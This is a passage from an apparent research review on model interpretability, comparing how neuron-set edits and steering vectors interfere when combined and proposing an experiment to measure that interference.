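Changing fewer neurons should reduce conflicts at shared neurons, although small sets for related tasks can still overlap heavily, as the past-tense and copying sets did. This does not address the other causes of interference, because sets with no neurons in common can still push the residual stream in the same direction or interact in later layers.

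Deng and colleagues provide the closest evidence, though they studied autoencoder features rather than neurons. For countries, they compared whole components with the single most influential feature from each. The single features succeeded in 83% of concept changes, 83% of relation changes and 75% of compound changes. If the concept and relation changes succeeded independently, 69% of compound changes would succeed. The single features were less effective overall than the full components but showed no more interference. For neurons, Naganna and colleagues found that larger intersections were harmful in division. This is consistent with an advantage for small sets, but the harm arose within one operation.

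None of the studies discussed here directly tests whether neuron sets interfere with each other less than steering vectors do. A researcher could test this by building a neuron set and a steering vector for both the past tense and French. For each method, they would measure the logit of the French past-tense form in the unmodified model, with each intervention alone, and with both together, then compare the interference between the two methods.

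A fair comparison of how well neuron sets and steering vectors combine would need the two methods to have equal effects on each task separately. Otherwise, the weaker method would appear to combine better simply because it did less. For small interventions, interference is roughly proportional to the product of the strengths of the two interventions being combined, so halving both strengths halves their separate effects but cuts the interference to about a quarter.
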